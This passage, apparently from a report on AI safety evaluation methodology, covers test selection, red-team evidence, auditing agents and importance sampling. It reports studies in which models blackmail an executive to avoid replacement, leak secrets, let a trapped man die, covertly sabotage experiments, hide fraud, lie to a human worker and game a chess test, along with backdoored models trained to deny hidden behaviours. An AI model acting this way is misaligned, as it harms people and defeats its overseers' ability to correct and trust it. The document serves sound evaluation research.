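Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing this diagram takes demanding knowledge, and say that any attempt to justify a transfer requires it. Cartwright's difficulty is the same, because one must already know which features matter, and testing in one setting may not reveal them. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, makes the same point about medicine, where judging whether a trial applies to a patient takes clinical rather than statistical expertise. Experts can also miss a feature that a machine has learned to use. Zech and colleagues, whom Mukundan and colleagues cite, found that systems for detecting pneumonia in X-rays performed unevenly across hospitals and could exploit information about which hospital an image came from. Matching the tests to the patients'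 ages and the frequency of the disease would not have revealed this.

Even so, drawing the diagram requires people to write the assumption down, which they have reasons to avoid. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that listing threats to a result looks prudent but stating the conditions for relying on it invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A developer does the same if it lists ways its tests could mislead but never states what would have to be true for the results to carry over.

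### How engineers describe the range of use

Software reliability engineers describe expected use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand a system will meet and the probability of each. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites John Musa's 1993 work for the idea. The profile supplies the shares of use that go into W. The office assistant's profile has had two entries so far, but a useful one would also separate requests by tool, by language and by whether they involve text from outsiders. Any kind of request the engineers forget to list goes into u.

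Makers of driverless cars also use an operational design domain, which sets limits instead of frequencies. It states the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as the types of road, the maximum speed and the weather. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the domain as part of the safety claim, and extending the conclusion beyond it requires more evidence. The paper cites the reports that California has required from companies testing such cars, which give the miles driven and the number of times the automation disengaged. Companies choose their own routes, vehicles and surroundings, so two companies with equally good cars could report very different disengagement rates. The state agency that publishes the reports does not offer them as a comparison.

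A domain contains situations that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as a car braking hard because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can handle known hazardous scenarios one by one, by changing the design or restricting the domain and then testing the change. They cannot write tests for unknown hazardous scenarios, so they search for them, for instance with long drives on public roads and randomly varied simulations. They can then handle each one they find the same way as the known ones. The developer must still argue that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low.

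For the office assistant, the company can estimate u in much the same way. It needs a random sample of real requests, but it does not have to run the assistant on them. If it draws 1,000 requests and each resembles a kind that the tests covered, the rule of three gives an upper bound on u of about 0.3 percent. A single request of a new kind would raise that bound and give the testers a kind to add. The estimate depends on judging resemblance correctly, and a reviewer who does not know that outside email matters would count a task with outside email as covered.

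### How public benchmarks compare with ordinary requests

Kaur measured how much two widely used safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench (which has 400 harmful prompts), differ from what people ordinarily ask. Kaur compared them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored the similarity of the texts in two ways. One score is based on the words the texts share, with more weight on rare words. The other uses a neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

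| Average similarity | By shared words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By both measures, the benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as they are to real queries. By two other measures, which compare whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as either is from the real queries. Kaur infers that the two benchmarks do not represent a common pattern of use, and that both draw from a narrow and partly redundant range of hostile prompts.

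Some of the gap is expected, because the items in any collection on one theme resemble each other more than they resemble mixed traffic. We also can't calculate W or u from such scores, because they measure wording and subject. A question about making a cake can be worded much like a question about making a bomb but have a very different chance of getting an unsafe answer.

Kaur also notes that the comparison is limited because LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks and other attempts at misuse, and a benchmark of hostile prompts could resemble those while differing greatly from ordinary use, as its designers intend. Kaur has therefore shown that a clean result on AdvBench is weak evidence about how a model handles a typical user's requests, but not that it is weak evidence about how it handles an attacker's. Researchers would need a large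 public collection of real attacks to settle the question about attackers. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

### Whether open-ended use has a distribution at all

Kaur's argument and the W·b + u bound both assume that there is a deployment distribution to compare the tests with. Mukundan and colleagues doubt this for open-ended conversation with a language model. They argue that being able to assign a probability to every possible input gives no reason to believe that future conversations will follow those probabilities. A user's next message depends on the model's last reply, the interface design and the user's task, and past conversations alone do not reveal the process behind the next one. They see no defensible way to read an average benchmark score as a guarantee unless the developer can justify the assumptions that connect its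 tests to future conversations.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reach a similar conclusion about agents by considering the variety of situations an agent can meet. They mainly criticize a common type of test in which a model reads a few sentences about a dilemma and picks one of several answers. In one such test, the model might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. A deployed agent would have to piece together the same facts from an email, a file directory and many unrelated office messages, and nobody would give it a list of options.

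More realistic tests would narrow this gap, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a further argument that applies to those tests too. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive because the car will behave much the same in the many untested situations. They argue that testers cannot assume this of an agent, whose behaviour is far more complex. Testers would need extensive evidence from a wide variety of situations, and a few serious lapses could overturn the general verdict. The two authors think the evidence available now cannot justify a claim about an agent's overall safety.

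These arguments are strongest against predictions. The company can count last month's requests, and those requests have a distribution, which is why developers find it useful to replay real conversations with a new model. Next month's requests are less certain. A new version gives different replies and so receives different follow-ups, and customers will probably give longer tasks to an assistant that has become better at them. Attackers are even harder to allow for, because they look for whatever fails. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, a kind of request that was almost absent last month can become common within days, and no value of W chosen from last month's records would cover that.

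For other changes in the mix, Bishop and Povyakalo show that the company needs only an upper limit on each kind's share, not the exact distribution. The number of clean tests needed for each kind is then about three times its largest plausible share, divided by the failure rate the company wants to rule out. Suppose the company is sure only that long tasks will never exceed 20 percent of requests. To keep the bound at 0.3 percent for every mix within that limit, it needs 1,000 short chats, in case they make up nearly all of use, and 200 long tasks. This meets much of the objection by Mukundan and colleagues, and takes 200 more tests than a fair sample would. It does not meet the objection about variety, because the 200 long tasks must still be a fair sample of long tasks. If long tasks differ from each other as much as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young believe, nobody yet knows how to draw such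 a sample.

### Limiting the claim, and keeping the system within it

The other response is to make a narrower safety claim. Mukundan and colleagues accept that developers may be able to defend a distribution for a bounded workflow. If the company sold a version of its assistant that only sorts incoming invoices into folders, the customer's invoices from last year would be a reasonable guide to next year's. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries covering tasks, user groups, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, along with evidence connecting the tests to those boundaries.

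Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, make a similar distinction among self-driving vehicles. Some perform limited, well-understood tasks in protected places, such as a crane that moves itself around a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine. Their safety requirements may be just as extreme, for example if they carry dangerous material through a chemical plant. But they are easier to develop and assess, because their surroundings are simpler and their makers are under less pressure to improve performance quickly.

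A safety claim limited to a particular domain is only as reliable as the controls that keep the system within it. Software can stop a driverless taxi from accepting a trip beyond the edge of its map, but fog may arrive mid-trip, so the car must also be able to detect fog and stop somewhere safe. If the company limits its safety claim for the office assistant to short chats with the tools switched off, it can disable the tools on its own servers, where the customer's employees can't switch them back on. Instructing the model not to use its tools would be a much weaker control, because the model might not follow the instruction.

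Boundaries that depend on the content of a request are harder to enforce. Suppose the company keeps the tools on and installs a filter to block long tasks. If the filter catches 98 percent of them, long tasks make up about 0.1 percent of the requests that reach the assistant, and 1,000 passes on short chats give a bound of about 0.4 percent. If it catches only 80 percent, that share rises to about 1 percent and the bound to 1.3 percent. The company therefore has to test the filter as well, on the requests that customers will send. Some customers will break a long task into short messages to get it past the filter.

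## How the choice of cases changes what they show

The bounds so far assumed that the company drew its tests at random, at least within each kind of request. But somebody at the company chose the 20 showcase scenarios. A selection rule is the procedure for deciding which cases to run and which results to report. The same results can be strong evidence under one rule and almost none under another, so a reader needs to know the rule to judge the results.

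### Five passes under two rules

Suppose the company shows a customer five scenarios, and the assistant behaves safely in all of them. The customer wants to know whether the assistant passes 95 percent of such scenarios or only 50 percent. If the company fixed the five scenarios before running any of them, an assistant with the 95 percent rate would pass all five with probability 0.95^5, or 0.774, and one with the 50 percent rate would do so with probability 0.5^5, or 0.031. The result is therefore about 25 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

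Now suppose the company ran 20 scenarios and showed the customer five that went well. It can do this whenever the assistant passes at least five of the 20. The better assistant is practically certain to do so, and the worse one does so with probability

1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2^20 = 0.994

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three and four passes in 20 runs. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.994, or about 1.006, so the customer has learned almost nothing. Even an assistant that passed only 23 percent of scenarios would have an even chance of getting at least five passes in those 20 runs.

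The customer sees the same five transcripts whichever rule the company used, and has to guess the rule. If the customer thinks the two rules are equally likely, the five passes favour the better assistant by only 1.7 to 1. A customer who is 90 percent sure that the company fixed the scenarios in advance should count the passes as favouring the better assistant by about 6 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 if certain.

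A longer showcase does not solve the problem if the company can keep running scenarios and show only the successes. An assistant that failed half of all scenarios would still pass at least 20 out of 50 about 94 percent of the time, enough to fill a showcase of 20. Even an honest tester chooses cases by their results when they discard a run because the assistant "misunderstood the task", or rewrite a scenario after an odd result.

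### What each rule supports

In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), the urban planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg argues that a single case can support a general conclusion, depending on which case it is and how the researcher chose it. He distinguishes random selection, which aims to represent a population, from selection that aims to get as much information as possible from a few cases. The table includes three of his selection rules (random, stratified and critical) and three others that are common in testing.

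| Selection rule | What a clean set of results supports | What the tester has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An upper bound on the failure rate in the population sampled | That the population is the one in the claim, and that every case in it could have come up |
| Stratified (random within each kind) | A bound for each kind, and for any mix of them | That the kinds capture the features that affect failure |
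| Typical | That the system copes with ordinary requests, without a rate | Records showing what is ordinary |
| Critical (chosen as especially hard) | That the system also copes with easier cases | That the cases are hard for this system |
| Convenient | That the system copes with these cases | That whatever made them convenient has no bearing on safety |
| Chosen after the results | That the system can pass | How many runs there were, and how the tester chose among them |

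Typical cases are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Twenty typical requests to the office assistant would be short chats with little at stake, and would leave out the long tasks involving outside email, where failures are most likely. Flyvbjerg argues more generally that an average case is often not the most informative.

Choosing test cases for convenience is sometimes harmless. If the company tests on Tuesday's requests because it happened to keep Tuesday's records, the result probably holds for Wednesday too. Preferring scenarios that are easy to score is more of a problem, because those tend to have a clear right answer, which may also make them easier for the assistant.

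### Failures that testers went looking for

Testers who look for failures also choose their cases, and they should justify their choices in the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the best-known example, a set of experiments from 2025. A model plays "Alex", an agent that reads all the email at a fictional company and can send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, it has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals. The model can accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

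Anthropic's researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to do harm. They tested 16 models from several developers, with 100 runs per model in each version.

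The versions differed in two pressures on the model, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. In a second scenario, somebody claiming to represent a rival firm asked the model for confidential blueprints. These eight models show how widely the results varied:

| Model | Blackmail under both pressures | Blackmail under threat alone | Leak under goal conflict alone |
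|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 percent | 86 percent | 57 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 percent | 73 percent | 100 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 percent | about 0 | 99 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 percent | 66 percent | 73 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 percent | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| GPT-4o | 15 percent | about 0 | 6 percent |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 percent | about 0 | 76 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 | 44 percent |

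When neither pressure was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked the documents, once in 100 runs. That comparison is good evidence that the pressures caused the behaviour.

The high rates reflect Anthropic's choice of scenario, not a choice of lucky runs. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios once each and reported the only blackmail attempt, that attempt might have been a fluke, but 96 attempts in 100 runs of one scenario cannot be. The rate therefore describes how Claude Opus 4 behaves in that situation, and a failure rate in real use also depends on how often such situations arise. Nobody knows how often they do, but if one long task in 100,000 put an agent in Alex's position, blackmail at 96 percent would add about one attempt per 100,000 long tasks. Anthropic thought these exact scenarios were unlikely to occur and knew of no such behaviour in real use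 at the time.

The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the blackmail rates. The prompts put the affair and the replacement close together, which may have encouraged the models to use the affair to stop the replacement. But when Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation, the model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in only 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. A more realistic scenario might therefore produce more blackmail.

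The rates are also a poor way to rank models, because Anthropic developed the prompts by testing them on Claude models and did not search for scenarios that would work especially well on others. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed under the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent.

Press reports omitted part of the selection rule. Anthropic's opening chart shows five popular models with misconduct rates between 79 and 96 percent, with a reference to the full chart, where four of the 16 models are at 15 percent or below. Fortune (2025) reported DeepSeek-R1's 79 percent as the lowest rate. The Jerusalem Post wrote of misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", although 96 percent was the share of runs in one scenario.

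### The comparison with ape language

A few weeks later, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers recorded impressive signs like this one but did not work out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

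Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in scheming research. In one often repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied to him to get past a test meant to block automated programs. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. A vague definition of failure has a similar effect. In a study of models that cheat at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when they may just have been bad moves.

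They object to the blackmail scenario for a different reason. A story designed to draw out a harmful act shows that a model can produce it, but reveals little about the model's propensity, meaning how inclined it is to act that way in less contrived circumstances. The objection about anecdotes is weaker, because Anthropic reported rates and ran a control. The control shows that the pressures in the scenario matter, but not how often a deployed agent will face them with no harmless option.

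The researchers reply that they never claimed to measure this. Aengus Lynch, the lead author of the blackmail study, explains in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that he wanted the most shocking demonstration possible to educate people about the risks. Whenever a model found a harmless option, such as emailing the chief executive, the team closed it off. He adds that the model could always have accepted its replacement. His co-author Evan Hubinger notes that Anthropic prominently stated that the results came from stress-testing and did not represent normal use.

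Political scientists call a study with this modest aim a plausibility probe. Levy, in *Case Studies*, compares it to an existence proof in mathematics and considers it useful in its place, but complains that scholars often use the label to excuse cases they have not justified. The blackmail study does support an existence claim. Summerfield and colleagues want even those claims to rest on behaviour that recurs, because one wrong line call does not show that a tennis player is cheating. The study meets that standard, with 96 attempts in 100 runs. An existence claim is enough for some decisions, such as whether an agent should be able to send email without approval. To estimate how much harm to expect, we would need to know how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely, which is the information José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, asks for in the Transformer article.

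### What later work found

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Anthropic already knew those scenarios, so the progress may not extend to others. Lynch and colleagues searched simulated deployments for new failures and found four kinds in recent models, including secretly altering an experiment and helping a company's founder hide a payment from investors.

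Lynch and colleagues ran the experiment scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. One other model interfered covertly once, and the remaining ten never did so covertly. But a model with no covert interference in 20 runs could still interfere covertly up to 13.9 percent of the time, even in this one scenario. Lynch and colleagues had also refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn against using the results to rank models.

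They also cite an incident from real use. A volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Coercion outside a test makes the existence claim more worrying, but a single incident doesn't show how often it happens either.

### Whether passing hard cases covers the easy ones

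A developer could use the same dilemmas to argue that a model is safe. If the model refuses to blackmail anyone even when it is about to be replaced and has no other way to prevent it, the developer could say, it will surely behave well when handling ordinary email. This is a hard-case argument, the inference that a system that passes harder cases will also pass easier ones.

In his 1975 work on crucial cases, the political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that a theory's success in a least-likely case, where circumstances are very unfavourable to it, is strong evidence that it holds elsewhere. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the singer's line about making it in New York. Flyvbjerg gives the example of a medical clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. The clinic chose a workplace that followed every safety rule, because damage there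 would make damage likely at less careful workplaces too. Conversely, a theory that fails in the most favourable circumstances will probably fail in others.

Suppose the office-assistant company tests 1,000 randomly drawn long tasks and no short chats, and the assistant passes them all. Short chats make up 95 percent of use, so the formula W·b + u gives an upper bound of about 95 percent on the failure rate. If the company may assume that the assistant is never more likely to fail in a short chat than in a long task, the bound falls to 0.3 percent. The safety claim then depends almost entirely on that assumption, which tests on long tasks cannot check.

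This reasoning assumes that what seems hard to the tester is also hard for the system. The clinic had good reason to make a similar assumption, since careless handling exposes workers to more solvent. Nobody has an equally good theory of what makes a request hard for a language model. Levy accepts crucial cases only where a theory makes fairly precise predictions and measurement error is low. Judging difficulty is not easy even for an expert. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study because rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in the country. He reasoned that if planning gave way to power in Aalborg, it would do so everywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he discovered that Aalborg's business lobby was also unusually strong, which invalidated the inference. He had missed this because researchers had studied local planning much more than local power.

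Anthropic's results give reason to doubt the premise. GPT-4.1 almost never blackmailed anyone when the threat of replacement was the only pressure, but it leaked the blueprints in 99 percent of runs when the only pressure was a goal conflict. A tester who considered the threat the harder test would have trusted GPT-4.1 with the blueprints. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests also involved different harmful acts.

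A third scenario kept both pressures and changed only the act. Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the emergency alert and let him die. Seven of the ten models whose results Anthropic reports did this less often than they blackmailed, as most people would expect. But DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 percent of runs and blackmailed in 79 percent, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

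The fraud scenario shows how the premise can fail. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and removed the record of a payment to the founder. When the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to make the payment look approved, it refused. GPT-5.5 would have passed a test containing only the last request. A blatant request may be the easiest for a model to recognise as wrong, even though testers may pick forged minutes as the hardest test because the forgery is so serious.

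To justify a hard-case argument, a developer would have to test its own system at several levels of difficulty and show that the failure rate rises with difficulty. This requires easy cases too, so the argument saves less testing. An adversarial search relies less on the tester's idea of difficulty because it looks for whatever makes the system fail.

The opposite is true of failures, which are more worrying when they happen under easy conditions. Llama 4 Maverick's single leak, which happened with no threat and no conflict, is arguably better evidence about ordinary office work than Claude Opus 4's 96 percent failure rate.

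### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest protection against choosing cases by their results is to register them in advance. Before the first run, the company would give its scenarios, the number of runs and the scoring rule to the customer or an outside body. Five passes would then be worth the full 25 to 1. Summerfield and colleagues recommend registration, and according to Transformer, researchers at their institute now define their hypotheses before they design the tests. Registration does not stop a company from choosing easy scenarios, or from registering several sets privately and reporting the best.

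The main drawback is the time this takes. Summerfield and colleagues concede that a study with every possible control might appear too late to matter, because models improve every few months, though they think the field has gone too far in favour of speed. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, expects that researchers will continue to need both quick exploration and rigorous experiments. A registered plan also leaves out failures nobody has thought of. Levy describes a way to combine exploration and testing, in which researchers develop a hypothesis on some cases and test it on others, because the cases that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it. A safety tester would search freely for failures, then register a prediction and test it on new scenarios, though this requires more scenarios.

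Publishing all the runs also helps, even after the tests are over. Suppose the company that showed five good runs published all 20. If 19 were passes, the results would favour the better assistant by about 20,000 to 1. If only ten were passes, they would favour the worse one by about 16 million to 1. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts from their experiment scenario. But few customers will read hundreds of long transcripts, and transcripts of real office work would expose private email. Published scenarios can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes them less useful as tests. Readers also have to trust that no runs were left out, unless an outsider kept the log.

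The third remedy is to limit the claim. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every empirical paper in psychology should state which people, materials, procedures and historical circumstances its findings should apply to, and why. One of its examples is an earlier experiment in which Lindsay and colleagues led students to "remember" a childhood prank that never happened. The statement proposed for that experiment warns readers not to use its rate of false memories to predict the rate of false memories of childhood abuse, and mentions that the interviewer was unusually good at making the suggestions. A similar statement for the blackmail study would warn readers not to apply the 96 percent figure to ordinary office work, and would mention how the researchers had refined the prompts.

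The company might write that it expects its results for the office assistant to hold for requests in English, with an employee present to confirm each deletion, and that it has no evidence about tasks involving outside email. Such a statement takes little effort to write, but it can only list limits that the company knows or suspects. It can also lose the company sales, since a competitor with the same evidence and no statement will seem to offer a safer product. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay see the same danger for researchers, whose work may look less important once they admit its limits, so they want journals to require the statement from all authors.

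## What deliberately hard and adversarial tests can establish

Testers often choose hard cases because a random sample would contain almost none. Suppose one request in 100,000 to the office assistant involves an email with hidden instructions to forward private files. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 1 percent chance of including such an email, and the company would need about 100 million requests to collect 1,000 such emails. Replaying past conversations with a new model has the same limit. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper describing the method, leaves such risks to traditional evaluations.

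The company can instead write 1,000 such emails itself. If the assistant handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its failure rate for this kind of request is 0.3 percent, so these emails would cause at most three failures in 100 million requests. This calculation assumes that the company knows how common such emails are and that its test emails resemble real ones. Attackers can make both assumptions false. Extending the result to ordinary requests also requires the hard-case argument.

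A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives the unsafe answer, even to a dangerous request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When each model gave only its most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent. These counts depend heavily on the language model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that received only harmless answers would still have a 63 percent chance of being counted as harmful.

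### What red teams and auditing agents do

A human red team usually starts with a particular harm, such as a leak of private files, and tries to make the system cause it. Members read each response before deciding what to try next. Specialists also judge the results, since it may take a chemist to tell whether an answer would help someone make a poison.

An auditing agent is a language model that does similar work with little supervision. It talks with the target model, follows up on anything odd and reports possible problems. One such agent, Petri, turns short written scenarios into long conversations. Some agents can also examine the target's internal computations.

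Searching finds failures that sampling would miss, but it gives no failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that an automated search can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice, and can miss other behaviour because it didn't try the inputs that trigger it. Testers can at least examine any failure a search finds, but if it finds none, they need to know how likely it was to find failures that exist.

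### When a failed search is evidence of safety

Kaur's likelihood ratio for clean benchmarks also works for a search. Let q1 be the probability that a red-team campaign finds a failure if the system is unsafe, and q0 the probability that it finds one if the system is acceptable. The second probability is rarely zero, because an acceptable system may still fail occasionally and testers may mistake a harmless response for a failure. For a campaign that finds nothing,

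likelihood ratio = (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. After a clean campaign, someone who began with even odds should give the system a 10 percent probability of being unsafe. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe, so one clean campaign provides 3.17 bits. A benchmark meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

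| q1 | q0 | Clean campaigns | Odds of an unsafe system divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 59,049 | 15.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 | 0 |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they are not estimates for any real procedure. The last two rows show why a red team's success rate against unsafe systems is not enough to interpret its results. If a campaign breaks nine in ten safe systems and nine in ten unsafe ones, neither its successes nor its failures help distinguish the two, although each success still proves that the system can fail.

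When a weak search finds a failure, that can be much stronger evidence than when it finds none. Suppose a test campaign has a 30 percent chance of reporting a failure if the system is unsafe (q1 = 0.3) and a 1 percent chance if it is safe (q0 = 0.01). A reported failure then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 30, while a clean campaign reduces them by only about 29 percent.

The table counts campaigns, not prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, because the prompts are not independent and q1 describes the success of the whole campaign. To get a second trial, the company has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting the prompts as separate trials.

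Even separate campaigns may miss the same flaws. Suppose one unsafe system in ten has a flaw that this type of campaign can never find, while the campaign always finds the flaws in the other nine. Then q1 is still 0.9, but repeating the campaign adds no evidence. Five clean campaigns would divide the odds by at most ten, rather than by 59,049. The company would learn more from a second team that works differently.

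### Trying the search on systems known to be unsafe

To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, a system known to be unsafe that they put through the same procedure. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. The number of control runs also limits how much a clean campaign can show. If a red team catches the control in all of ten independent campaigns, q1 could still be as low as 0.74 at 95 percent confidence. If q0 is 0.1, a clean campaign against the real target might then divide the odds that it is unsafe by only about 3.5. Showing that q1 is at least 0.9 with the same confidence requires catching the control in 29 out of 29 campaigns.

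Measuring q0 is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Testers who know only an upper limit on q0 can use that limit in the formula, which then understates the evidence from a clean search.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest public set of positive controls for hidden behaviour. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained half on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then trained all of them, by one of two methods, not to admit to it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

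The agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of its runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another model generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. If a real audit caught hidden flaws at these rates and never raised a false alarm, someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a model was flawed should still put that chance at 39 percent after one conversation-only audit found nothing, or 30 percent if the audit used the best tool.

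Success rates differed greatly between behaviours, which the averages don't show. In ordinary conversation, the agent identified "Animal Welfare" in 60 of 64 runs but "Defer To Users" in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, it identified "Animal Welfare" in 37 runs and "Defer To Users" in 41. Auditors who repeat one method many times may therefore keep missing a behaviour that another method would find quickly.

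The models' training mattered as much. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and its advantage on those models largely disappeared when the researchers had also used the stronger of their two methods to prevent confessions. Nobody knows which group an accidentally misaligned model would resemble, so it is unclear which of these rates to use as q1.

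Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools exposed useful evidence but did not improve the auditing agent's results. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess.

AuditBench was easier than a pre-release audit in some ways and harder in others. Its agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. But the agent ran on a fairly small model and had to name the behaviour, while a real auditor would only have to notice that something was wrong. The experiment also gives no estimate of q0, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always made its guesses.

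Human reviewers may catch sabotage that automated agents miss. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, an auditing exercise caught models that engaged in overt sabotage only when people read the transcripts. Automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. They could read the full reasoning behind each action for the three Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. If sabotage is easier to spot in a model's reasoning than in its actions, q1 was lower for GPT-5 and its clean result is weaker evidence.

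Alexa Pan's July 2026 analysis for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concerns the wider question of how reliably developers' pre-release assessments would detect a misaligned model. To answer it, a developer would need to measure q1 for its whole assessment, including the people who decide which warning signs to pursue, and tests of a single agent cannot do that. The measured value will also be too high if the real model recognises the assessment as a test and the positive control does not.

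### Weighting hard cases to recover a failure rate

Importance sampling lets testers run far more dangerous cases than ordinary use contains and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. They give each test a weight, which is how often that case occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in the tests. They then take a weighted average:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of (weight × result)

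Here n is the number of tests, and the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose one request in 1,000 to the assistant involves a hostile email. The company runs 1,000 tests, 500 with a hostile email and 500 drawn from all other requests. The weight is 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, for each test with a hostile email and 0.999 / 0.5, or 1.998, for each of the others. If the assistant fails 20 of the hostile-email tests and none of the others, the estimate is

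(20 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.00004

or four failures in 100,000 requests. The company would have to draw about 500,000 requests at random to see 20 failures at that rate.

The estimate depends on the assumed share of hostile emails. If they make up one request in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the true rate is ten times higher.

The estimate also depends on where the failures occur. If the assistant had failed one of the ordinary requests, the estimate would have been about two in 1,000, some fifty times higher. Even with no failures in 500 ordinary requests, the failure rate on such requests could be six in 1,000, far above the estimate of four in 100,000. Importance sampling therefore reduces the amount of testing needed only if the testers have other reason to believe that nearly all failures occur in the cases they test heavily.

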